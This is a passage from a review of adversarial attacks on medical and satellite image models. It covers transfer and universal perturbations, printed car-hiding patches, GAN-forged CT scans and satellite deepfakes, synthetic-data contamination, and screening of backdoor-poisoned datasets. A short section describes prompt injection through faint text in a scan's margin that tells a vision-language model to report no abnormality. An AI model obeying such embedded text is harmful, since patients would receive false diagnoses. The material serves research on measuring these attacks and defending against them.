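These figures show how severe a transferred attack can be, but the surrogate was built using knowledge of the target that an outsider would rarely have. Both models used the same network design and started from a model already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs.

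### How much the surrogate's training images matter

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, pointed out that earlier studies of hidden medical models, including the one by Finlayson and colleagues, had trained the surrogate and the target on the same images. This is plausible if a company trains only on public data, but not if it uses private scans.

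The team therefore divided three public datasets into halves, keeping all of a patient's images in the same half. The datasets contained retina photographs, chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, and lymph node tissue slides. The team trained the target model on one half and the surrogate on the same half, all of the other half, or 50% of the other half. They also varied whether the two models had the same design.

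The table gives the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so a lower score means a more successful attack. Each figure is an average over two attack methods and two network designs. None of the models was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Surrogate's design | Surrogate's images | Retinas | X-rays | Tissue |
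|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same as target | Different | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same as target | Different, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Different | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Different, half as many | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An attacker who guesses the target model's design correctly but lacks its training images does clearly worse than one who has both. For X-rays and tissue, however, using the wrong design weakens the attack more than using the wrong images, and getting both wrong weakens it little further. The attacker's images came from the same datasets as the target's, so they shared hospitals, scanners and labelling methods. A private hospital archive would probably differ more, and attacks might transfer even less well.

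Private images offer much less protection when both models are pretrained on ImageNet. In another test, Bortsova and colleagues split the images in half, then trained the surrogate on one half and the target on a tenth of the other. This resembles a hospital with a small private collection facing an attacker with a large public one. When neither model was pretrained on ImageNet, the attack barely lowered the retina target's score, from 0.61 to 0.60. When both were, the score dropped from 0.88 to 0.13, or to 0.45 if the surrogate had a different design. The drop for X-rays was much smaller, from 0.69 to 0.58 at worst.

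This is probably because both models retain some of what they learned from the photographs, so they respond to new images in similar ways. The retina models had benefited most from ImageNet and were also the most exposed, which fits this explanation. But starting from ImageNet also made the small retina model considerably more accurate on clean images, so the hospital has to weigh accuracy against exposure.

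### One alteration that works on many images

The attacks so far compute a new alteration for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern *δ* that makes a model change its answer for most images. It must satisfy the same size limit:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for most *x*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

To find a single pattern that fools a model on many images, an attacker starts with a blank pattern and goes through a collection of images. For each image, the attacker's program adjusts the pattern to push the model towards a wrong answer, then shrinks the pattern if it is too strong. The finished pattern can be added to any new image without further calculation, so the attacker does not need to see that image in advance. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) showed that such patterns work against models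 for skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and pneumonia.

These methods normally build the pattern from medical images. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) tested whether ordinary photographs would also work. They built patterns from 100,000 photographs, using either ImageNet or Open Images, another public collection. They targeted ImageNet-pretrained models that classify skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

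The patterns were almost imperceptible. On the main network design, they changed the model's answer for about 80% of skin images, 40–60% of retinal scans and 50% of X-rays. At the same strength, patterns built from medical images changed the answer more often, while random patterns did so far less often than either.

The 50% figure for X-rays understates the damage. The pattern made the model label nearly everything "normal", and half the test patients were actually normal. A 50% change in answers therefore means the model missed most of the pneumonia cases.

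The team also tried to force particular answers. Patterns from ImageNet made the main model label 97.1% of skin images as melanoma, the same share as patterns from medical images. But against a different network design, the ImageNet melanoma pattern succeeded on only 10.5% of images, little better than a random pattern. For pneumonia, ImageNet patterns had a 60.0% success rate against the main model, compared with 97.8% for patterns built from X-rays and 45.0% for random ones.

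Training the target from scratch, without ImageNet, helped protect it against the photograph-based patterns in two of the three tasks. Even at twice the strength, these patterns changed only 50.0% of answers on skin images and 22.2% on X-rays, compared with 92.7% and 45.9% for patterns made from medical images. On retinal scans, both kinds of pattern changed about 75% of answers.

These results are limited because Minagi and colleagues replaced the medical images but still used the target model's own parameters to compute the patterns. They argue that attackers could often obtain the parameters, because many research models are open source and hospitals may share trained models in place of patient data. Attackers are less likely to obtain the parameters of a commercial product that runs on a company's servers.

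The two studies suggest that withholding medical images protects some models much more than others. It does little for a model whose parameters are public, because an attacker can use photographs instead. It helps more when the model is hidden and its developer has trained it from scratch on private scans. Many hidden medical models fall between these cases because they begin from a public model. Their protection depends on the task, as the differing retina and X-ray results show.

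### A public set of adversarial satellite images

In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) published a dataset of ready-made adversarial satellite images, called UAE-RS, so that others could test their own models' defences. Each image has its own alteration, and "universal" here means that the alteration works against many different models.

The usual attacks push a surrogate towards a wrong final answer, but that answer depends heavily on the particular model. Xu and Ghamisi instead targeted the surrogate's first layers, which detect simple features such as edges and textures and behave similarly in networks with very different designs.

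In the version called Mixcut-Attack, the program stitches together strips from ten images of different classes. It then alters the chosen image so that the surrogate's first layers respond to it as they would to the stitched picture, while also making the surrogate's final answer worse. The program alters the image in five steps and carries forward part of each earlier step's direction, an existing technique called momentum. In a test of each part's contribution, momentum improved Mixcut-Attack more than the new method of targeting the first layers did.

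The table shows results for AID, the aerial scene dataset described in the previous section. Each row uses a different surrogate. The last three columns give the average success rate against the eight other networks, counting any wrong answer as a success.

| Surrogate | One-step attack on the surrogate itself | One-step attack on others | Five-step attack on others | Mixcut-Attack on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
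| AlexNet | 88.7% | 19.4% | 48.0% | 72.9% |
| ResNet18 | 82.2% | 27.7% | 63.6% | 85.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 55.0% | 21.8% | 59.3% | 85.2% |
| RegNetX-400MF | 60.5% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 68.8% |

The one-step attack transfers poorly, and some of its few successes may be images the target model would have misclassified anyway. Mixcut-Attack transfers well even from AlexNet, the oldest of these designs, so an attacker does not need to guess the target's design.

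Results for segmentation varied more. The best surrogate used a related method that blends the ten images instead of stitching them. It reached 52–72% against other networks on the Vaihingen aerial photographs but only 26–53% on the Zurich Summer satellite images.

Within each dataset, the surrogates and targets apparently all trained on the same images. The medical experiments showed that this arrangement favours the attacker most, so a company that trains on its own satellite archive might be harder to attack.

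UAE-RS is dual-use in the same way as the datasets it comes from. Its images are of little use to an attacker because they are altered copies of particular pictures in public test sets, and a deployed model would receive new pictures. The method is more useful, and Xu and Ghamisi also released its code.

### Attacking satellite models with everyday photographs

*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker with much less information. The attacker has no satellite images and knows only which public model the target's developer started from, not the target's task or parameters.

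The attack exploits how developers adapt such models. A network trained on ImageNet turns each picture into a long list of numbers, each produced by a unit called a neuron. Developers then train a new final layer to sort satellite scenes using those numbers. The team used 5,000 ImageNet photographs to find a pattern that drives a few of these neurons to extreme values. Adding the pattern to a satellite image disturbs the same neurons in the adapted model, so the final layer receives misleading numbers.

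The strongest version targeted twelve neurons. The team computed ten patterns for each public model and added each one to every test image, so the patterns were also universal perturbations in the usual sense.

| Public model | UC Merced, clean | UC Merced, attacked | AID, clean | AID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.2% | 11.5% | 89.7% | 5.4% |
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 14.4% | 90.4% | 6.8% |
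| VGG11 | 90.8% | 28.3% | 89.8% | 16.1% |
| VGG19 | 91.3% | 16.8% | 87.4% | 8.9% |

When the attacker guessed the wrong public model, accuracy still fell by an average of 48 percentage points on UC Merced and 60 on AID. For satellite models of this type, withholding the training images would do little to prevent this attack.

Two choices in this experiment made the attack easier. First, the developers retrained only the last one to three layers of the public model. Retraining the whole network would alter the neurons that the attacker relies on, perhaps enough to weaken the pattern. Second, each pixel could change by up to about 6% of the full brightness range, compared with 1% in the main experiments by Bortsova and colleagues. The two success rates are therefore not directly comparable, and a person examining a satellite image closely might notice the stronger pattern.

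### Printed patterns photographed from above

The attacks above all change digital files, but *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* tested whether printed patterns could hide real cars from a detector. The detector was a public model further trained on Cars Overhead with Context, a public set of overhead car images. The researchers knew all its parameters, as an attacker might if a developer used open-source software.

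They designed one pattern for the roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, to lie on the ground around the car. A driver could park between the strips without modifying the car. When computing the patterns, the team penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also varied the size, angle and lighting during training so the patterns would still work in a real photograph.

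The researchers photographed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone at 60 metres. In one example, the ground strips lowered the detector's confidence that it had found a car from 0.914 to 0.288. Roof patterns lowered the scores of two other cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. All three lowered scores are below the 0.5 cut-off that the researchers used when collecting detections.

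The effect varied greatly with conditions. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) is probably not an independent test, because it used the same patch sizes, sites and camera heights, and its table of physical results cites an earlier work. Woo and Lee divided the average confidence with a pattern by the average without one. On the street, roof patterns gave ratios of 0.197 to 0.343. In the car park, the ratio was 0.208 in shade but 0.509 and 0.746 in sunlight. At 0.746, a car that normally scored 0.9 would score about 0.67, and the detector would still find it.

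The ground strips had lowered confidence most in the digital tests, but once printed they did worse than the roof pattern, with ratios of 0.429 and 0.748. The digital results therefore did not predict which design would work better outdoors.

Covering the roof also accounts for part of the effect. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 56% to 20%, while the optimised pattern lowered it to 6%. The gap between the two patterns was wider in the detector's confidence scores, which fell by 73% with the optimised pattern and 29% with the random one.

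These cameras were also much closer than a satellite would be. In a satellite image at 0.3 metres per pixel, the roof pattern would cover about four pixels by three, and in a Sentinel-2 image the whole car would be smaller than a pixel. The experiment is better evidence about drones and low-flying aircraft than about satellites.

### Instructions written into scans

Attackers can also exploit vision-language models because these models can read text in an image. An attacker could write an instruction to report no abnormality in the margin of a scan, in letters too small or faint for a doctor to notice. The model may treat these words as part of its instructions instead of part of the picture.

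This attack is a form of prompt injection and requires no surrogate model or gradient. Public scans would mainly give an attacker material for practice, and withholding them would offer little protection because the attacker could test the wording on any image.

### The dispute over realistic threat models

Critics can argue that the threat models in this research, which set out what an attacker wants, knows and can do, credit the attacker with too much knowledge and ability. In every experiment described above, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, often with full knowledge of the models' design or parameters. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre whose members helped write the *Science* article, acknowledged that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact in the real world. The fraud cases also assumed that insurers would come to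 rely on software to approve payments.

Someone who can change pixels between the scanner and the diagnostic software could often do simpler damage, such as editing the written report or substituting a forged scan. This is a strong argument against outside hackers using adversarial examples. The argument is weaker for fraud, because a doctor who bills an insurer already controls the images. The doctor also wants the rest of the record to stay genuine in case someone checks it.

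Another objection is that real conditions spoil carefully computed changes. Finlayson and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on self-driving cars, which argued that adversarial examples might be just a "curiosity" because a car sees each object from constantly changing distances and angles. They reply that medical imaging is different because technicians position patients and set exposures in standard ways, and the attacker can alter the file after the scan. This reply does not apply to printed patterns seen from the air, where the difference between sun and shade in the car park supports the objection.

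Researchers also disagree about how easy medical models are to attack. Ma and colleagues (2021) concluded that they are easier to fool than models for everyday photographs, because much smaller changes to the image are enough. But their attacker had full knowledge of the model. Bortsova and colleagues tested attacks in which the target model was hidden from the attacker. They found that the changes became visible before the attack was highly effective, and concluded that medical systems "may not be very easy to attack". On X-rays, a change of 1% of the brightness range was already faintly visible. At half that strength, the target's AUC fell only from 0.75 to between 0.61 and 0.65.

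However, that conclusion came from models trained from scratch. When the surrogate and target had the same design and training images and were both pretrained on ImageNet, the 1% change, which was almost imperceptible in retina photographs, reduced the AUC on them from 0.94 to 0.00. Many medical models are pretrained on ImageNet, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* assumed full knowledge of the target to measure the most damage an attacker could do. That assumption is useful for testing defences, because a defence that relies on a secret design may fail once someone discovers the design, but it gives a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed in practice. To estimate practical success, Bortsova and colleagues recommend varying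 the attacker's knowledge, including knowledge of the training images, and setting the strength of the image changes according to what a person would notice.

They also suggest deciding which medical systems need protection by asking whether users have a reason to manipulate the result and whether they could alter the input unnoticed. Software that approves insurance payments based on images the claimant supplies meets both conditions. A hospital's internal tool for sorting urgent scans may meet neither, even if it would fail every laboratory test.

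## Forged scans and satellite scenes built from public images

The small changes described in the previous section fool software, but people do not notice them. A forger wants to fool people as well, for example by showing a tumour that the patient does not have or a neighbourhood that does not exist. Generative models make this much easier by producing new images that resemble their training images, which can come from public datasets.

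### How a model learns to forge

The older forgeries in this section come from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator whenever the discriminator succeeds, so the fakes improve. After training, the forger keeps only the generator.

To edit part of a real image, a forger can train the generator to fill gaps. The training program blanks out the middle of each example, and the generator learns to fill it in from the surrounding image. Its training examples determine what it adds, so a generator trained only on tumours will fill any gap with a tumour.

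Many newer generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise that has been added to images. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a written description. Diffusion models can also fill in missing parts of an existing image.

### Adding and removing lung cancer

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that altered three-dimensional scans automatically. It was trained on 888 lung CT scans from the public LIDC-IDRI dataset. One generator learned to add large nodules (small round growths), which can indicate cancer. Only 169 nodules in the scans were the right size to train it, but shifting, flipping and rotating them produced 11,323 training examples. A second generator learned from tiny benign nodules, so it replaced large nodules with harmless-looking tissue. The system altered only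 a small cube around each nodule.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the test. The team had added cancer to 30 and removed it from another 30. The remaining 20 were genuine, half with cancer and half without. The team then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the fake and removed nodules in 20 more scans, five of each of the four kinds.

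| Alteration | Misdiagnosed without warning | Misdiagnosed after warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

In the first test, the radiologists made only one mistake in 60 readings of genuine scans, so the forgeries clearly caused the errors. The exact percentages are less certain. The paper's patient-by-patient results give 90% for removed cancer without a warning, not 94%. Each figure after the warning is based on only 15 readings. The paper also gives higher figures after the warning, 70% and 90%, which match an average that includes a computer model that was fooled every time.

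The warning helped the radiologists more with added cancer than with removed cancer, probably because an added nodule gave a suspicious reader something to inspect, while a removed one left only ordinary-looking tissue. Even after the warning, they were 61% accurate at detecting added nodules and 39% accurate at detecting removed ones, and they flagged some genuine scans as fake.

The team also tested a cancer-screening model that had won a $1 million competition. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans from which nodules had been removed.

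The team also tried a cruder forgery, pasting real nodules into healthy scans by computer, but it did not work. One of the radiologists recognised all ten fakes, although they also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted nodules did not fit the surrounding tissue, whereas the generator had learned to match it.

The forger must still gain access to the scan before the radiologist reads it. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans of a medical dummy on the hospital's internal network, which did not encrypt them.

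### What readers make of newer fakes

The largest recent test appeared in *Radiology* in March 2026. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists in six countries 264 X-rays, half of them fake. One set contained fakes of various body parts made by GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the other contained fake chest X-rays made by RoentGen, an open-source diffusion model from Stanford.

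The radiologists first rated the quality of the GPT-4o set without knowing that it contained fakes. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only seven of the 17 noticed. Once warned, they correctly classified 75% of the GPT-4o set and 70% of the RoentGen set as real or fake. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. Of the AI models tested on the same set, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 scored 83%, and two others scored below 60%.

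These scores would be of limited use in a hospital, where fakes are presumably rare. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is fake, and a radiologist correctly identifies 75% of real images and 75% of fakes. Checking 1,000 X-rays would produce about 250 false alarms, with a 75% chance of catching the one fake.

The radiologists correctly diagnosed about 92% of both the real and the fake X-rays, according to JUCM, the *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine*. The fakes therefore showed recognisable injuries and diseases. Their faults were mostly excessive neatness, such as very smooth bones, symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures. A better generator could remove these faults, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

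The results cannot be compared directly with those from 2019, because Tordjman's team used entirely artificial, two-dimensional images, while Mirsky's team edited small parts of real three-dimensional scans. But both teams found that a warning helps, though many errors remain.

Forgers also no longer need to train their own system. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used Nano Banana, Google's general image editor, to change clinical attributes in real medical images and test which visual cues diagnostic models rely on. But the synthetic images had visible faults. Most chest X-rays showed too much of the body, and some ultrasound images had stray white borders.

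Some companies' safeguards block such requests. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* asked four AI assistants for pictures of skin cancers. ChatGPT and Gemini produced them, while Claude and Copilot refused, citing patient safety. A refusal does not stop anyone from using an open-source generator such as RoentGen.

### Fabricated city scenes

Bo Zhao and colleagues created the first dataset of fake satellite images in 2021. The University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) describes how they trained a GAN on maps and satellite photographs of one city, so that it learned how mapped streets and buildings look from above, and then gave it a map of Tacoma, Washington. A model trained on Seattle filled Tacoma with low buildings and greenery, and one trained on Beijing added taller buildings and dark shadows. In both cases, the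 roads and building positions still resembled the real ones, so comparing the fake with a street map might not expose it.

The dataset contained 8,064 images, half of them real, according to GeekWire. To detect the fakes, the team measured 26 features of three kinds. Spatial features describe patterns among neighbouring pixels, histogram features describe the overall mix of colours and brightness, and frequency features separate broad shapes from fine detail. Detection worked best with all three combined, reaching an F1 score of 83%.

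Later that year, *Geo-DefakeHop* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) raised the score on this dataset above 95%. Its detector relies on GANs often getting edges and fine textures wrong, even when they reproduce broad shapes well. GANs can also leave faint repeating patterns. People barely notice such details, but a program can measure them. Compressing the images or adding noise hid some of the fine detail, so the detector also used coarser features and still scored above 95%. These results cover only one type of generator and three cities.

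Sun's *DeepSatellite* tested detection on more varied fakes, with 50,000 images collected using five generators and four image sources. Existing detectors were about 85% accurate and people about 65%.

### Whether detectors recognise unfamiliar forgeries

Recent detectors score well on fakes from generators whose images they trained on. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) compared two detectors using about 134,000 real and fake satellite images. A vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of an image, was 95.1% accurate, compared with 87.0% for a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

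Even a very simple detector can do well under these conditions. *TerraDiT* (2026), which introduces a satellite image generator, trained a separate small detector for each generator it compared. The F1 scores ranged from 93% to 99% on fakes from SDXL, an older general-purpose diffusion model. But someone checking a suspicious image usually does not know which generator made it, so they cannot choose the matching detector.

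In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, published in *Remote Sensing* in June 2026, Zaveri and Maiya tested 20 network designs on real satellite images and three kinds of manipulated ones: AI-generated changes, slight pixel changes that fool classifiers, and conspicuous adversarial patches. Some networks had trained on ordinary photographs, some on satellite data, and some on both images and text. Each had to detect a manipulation and identify its type.

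When the training and test images came from the same source, the networks usually recognised AI-generated changes and patches. Their most common error was confusing slight pixel changes with untouched images. They performed worse on versions of the manipulations absent from training and on images from other sources. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that a high benchmark score does not guarantee reliable screening in practice. An organisation buying a detector would therefore need to test it on its own satellite images and on images from generators newer than the detector.

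A forger may also change only one building or road, and a detector that labels the whole picture would not show where. Datasets for locating such edits are still at an early stage. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) released a prototype dataset of 60 satellite images. They edited half of them by pasting in other material or filling gaps with a diffusion model, and marked which pixels had changed. *GDD* (2026) is a newer dataset for the same task.

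### Altered satellite images in public use

In July 2026, Google added AI image generation to its satellite imagery, then paused the feature after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*). One generated picture showed fires on and around Iran's Kharg Island in the Persian Gulf. *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argued that the feature made abuse much easier. Users of such tools don't need a public dataset or training in machine learning.

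Some forgeries do not involve AI. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps under repeated squares of trees. The repetition looked suspicious, and images from other providers showed the buildings underneath. Comparing a suspect image with an independent one can expose a fake however the forger made it, but it requires another image of the same place from about the same time.

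Training people may help too, though much existing advice is about ordinary photographs. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a 30-minute session made government analysts better at spotting AI-generated images. The session covered signs such as deformed hands and garbled lettering, which seldom appear in satellite scenes. Its advice on inconsistent shadows and perspective would be more useful there.

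### Synthetic images in later training sets

Forged images can also end up in public datasets. If a forger removes a tumour from a scan and labels it healthy, the label matches the picture, so comparing the two will not reveal the forgery. A perceptual hash would probably match the edited scan to its original without revealing the edit. A completely fabricated scan would have no original to match.

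Contamination can happen without a forger if someone uploads synthetic images for a harmless purpose and others later mistake them for real ones. If developers train a new generator on those images and the cycle repeats, the generated images can drift away from reality, a process called model collapse.

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on real chest X-rays, used its output to train the next one, and continued for four generations. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which rises as a set of images becomes less like the real set, increased from 22.9 in the first generation to 115.9 in the fourth.

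Signs of common conditions, such as an enlarged heart, stayed fairly stable, but pneumonia became less frequent. The share of images showing men rose from 53% to 70%. Even the first generator can lose unusual cases. For example, the model in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images* could not reliably produce rare types of polyp.

Synthetic images were also worse than real ones for training diagnostic models. He and colleagues trained models on either 5,000 real X-rays or 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested them all on real images. Training on the synthetic set lowered the AUC by 0.13 for lung lesions and 0.08 for fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones gave no consistent benefit. However, the review *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* reports that deliberately adding synthetic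 images can substantially improve diagnostic models. The benefit probably depends on the generator and the disease.

He and colleagues then tried mixing real images into every generation. This reduced the damage but did not prevent it:

- **Age:** With no real images, the patients' apparent ages differed from the true distribution by an average of 10.3 years. The difference was 10.5 years with 25% real images, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%.
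- **Sex:** A 50% mix kept the share of men at 52.6%, close to the original, but results varied with the proportion of real images.
- **Image quality:** More real images slowed the decline. Selecting the best synthetic images also helped, making a 25% mix nearly as good as an unselected 50% mix.

Using five times as many synthetic images by the fourth generation barely helped, improving the FID only from about 192 to 172.

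A simple calculation shows why mixing may only limit the loss. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) writes the training data for each new round as

*q*ᵢ = *α* · *p*_data + (1 − *α*) · *p̂*ᵢ

Here *α* is the share of fresh real images, *p*_data is the distribution of real images, and *p̂*ᵢ is the distribution produced by the current generator. Suppose each generator reproduces only 80% of the rare findings in its training data. Without fresh real images, the fourth generator would produce 41% of the true number (0.8⁴), and later ones would approach zero. The figure would level off at 50% if real images made up 25% of every round, and at 75% if they made up 75%.

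Earlier experiments disagree about how much real data is enough, perhaps partly because they added synthetic images in different ways. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* cites a 2025 study by Kazdan and colleagues, in which models collapsed when synthetic data replaced real data but could remain stable when it accumulated alongside real data. Public image collections are usually closer to the second case, since new uploads do not delete old scans. The all-synthetic experiments are therefore closer to a worst case, and He and colleagues, who ran them, acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual.

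Contamination can also enter through labels. In another experiment, He and colleagues kept the X-rays real but trained each new report-writing model on the previous model's reports. After four generations, the share of reports that declared "no acute findings" despite serious disease had risen from 13% to 40%. The results for individual diseases are less reliable, because the paper gives conflicting figures for collapsed lungs. Datasets such as ChestX-ray14 take their labels from radiologists' reports, so a hospital that built a similar dataset from uncorrected AI reports could end up with false labels on genuine scans.

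*Who's afraid of synthetic data?* recommends capping the ratio of synthetic to real data and keeping a set of real examples out of training as a reference. Someone merging public datasets must know which images are synthetic to do either. Signed origin records could supply that information, but many copies of medical datasets on Kaggle lack even a description.

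## Screening datasets for poisoned images

A curator who receives a dataset without a reliable history can start by looking at the images. Inspection catches visible patches and crude label swaps but works poorly against clean-label poisoning. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct.

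Automatic screening usually begins by training a model on the suspect data. A model that has learned a backdoor trigger often responds to poisoned images in unusual ways, which can help the curator find them. The curator discards the model afterward, so the backdoor does no harm.

### Outliers in a model's internal features

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Images of the same class tend to have similar features, but those of poisoned images may differ because the model classifies them partly by the trigger.

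Activation clustering, an early method from 2018, takes the features of all images with the same label and splits them into two groups. If the groups separate clearly, the curator removes the smaller one. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) notes that the method can fail on clean-label attacks. The poisoned images in these attacks may not form a separate group.

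Ordinary variety within a class causes the opposite problem, since an unusual but genuine image can also stand apart. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, try to subtract this variety using about 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image with features *h*, their program finds the blend of trusted images that comes closest to it and keeps what is left over:

*r* = *h* − Σ *α*ⱼ*h*ⱼ

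Here *h*ⱼ are the features of the trusted images, and the weights *α*ⱼ are positive and add to 1. A single large remainder is weak evidence of poisoning, but if many remainders in a class point in the same direction, a shared trigger may be the cause. The program first picks out classes with an abnormally strong shared direction, then flags the images in those classes that lie furthest along it.

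The team compared this detector, SCR, with eight others on three standard datasets of small everyday images, using up to twelve attacks per dataset. The table gives average results for five of the nine detectors. In each cell, the first figure is the share of poisoned images caught and the second is the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Lowest share caught in any attack |
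|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 98.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 17.2% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 17.6% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 0% |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% | 0% |

The last column matters most to a curator, who does not know which attack to expect. Each of the older detectors failed badly against at least one attack on every dataset. SPECTRE did too, even though the team gave it the class under attack and the number of poisoned images.

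SCR's results depend heavily on first identifying suspicious classes. Without that step, it wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean images. The step compares each class with the others, so it needs several classes. It divides a class's distance from the median by the typical distance, and flags the class if the result exceeds 10. With only two classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", both are equally far from the median, so the result cannot exceed 1 and SCR would never flag anything at this threshold.

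The tests also used fairly high concentrations of poisoned images, at least 10% of the target class in the clean-label attacks. An attacker who hid 250 altered X-rays among 500,000 labelled "no finding" would poison 0.05% of that class.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* screens captioned web images, which have no classes to compare, by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours in the model's feature space. An image much further from its neighbours than they are from theirs is probably an outlier. This old statistical technique worked well on CLIP-type models, where detectors designed for labelled images could fail. It can screen a dataset the size of CC-3M in 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. The search also found an accidental backdoor already in CC-3M, which a popular open-source model had learned.

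Another clue is how easily the model learns each image. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that most poisoned images have a low loss by the end of training, because the trigger is easy to learn. But some clean images have an equally low loss, so no fixed cut-off separates poisoned images from clean ones.

### Finding images to trust

Many detectors, including SCR, need a set of images that the curator knows to be clean. Han and colleagues cite tests in which the performance of five such methods collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of the methods perform worse than guessing. A curator who picks the trusted images from the suspect dataset could easily include a poisoned one, given how many clean-label poisons the professional annotators missed.

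Han and colleagues propose using confirmed poisoned images as well as clean ones. Their program compares every other image with both groups and flags those that more closely resemble the poisoned group. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks aimed at one chosen picture, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. This approach suits a curator who has already caught part of an attack, for example after a forensic investigation, but it offers little help in finding the first poisoned image.

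### Reconstructing possible triggers

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a trained model. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, takes the model and some clean images, and searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign all of them to a chosen class *t*. It minimises

*L*(*f*(*x* with patch), *t*) + *λ* · |*m*|

where *L* is the loss, |*m*| is the size of the patch and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The program repeats this for every class. Turning a forest into a river normally requires changing much of the picture, but a backdoor provides a shortcut. A class that needs an unusually small patch is therefore suspect, and the curator can search the training images for something resembling that patch.

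Reconstruction looks for small triggers, so it can miss those that cover the whole image, such as a slight change in tone. It also needs a lot of computation. It was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, according to the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*), though TrojAI tested finished models, not datasets. The programme also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that models learn from innocent data, such as associating cows with grass. Reconstruction can detect one of these and lead a curator to mistake it for an attack.

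### Eight defences tested on satellite images

In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested eight published defences on EuroSAT. They put a white square in the corner of 10% of the training images, relabelled those images "river", and repeated the experiment with nine square sizes, from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10 pixels. The backdoor worked every time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 93%.

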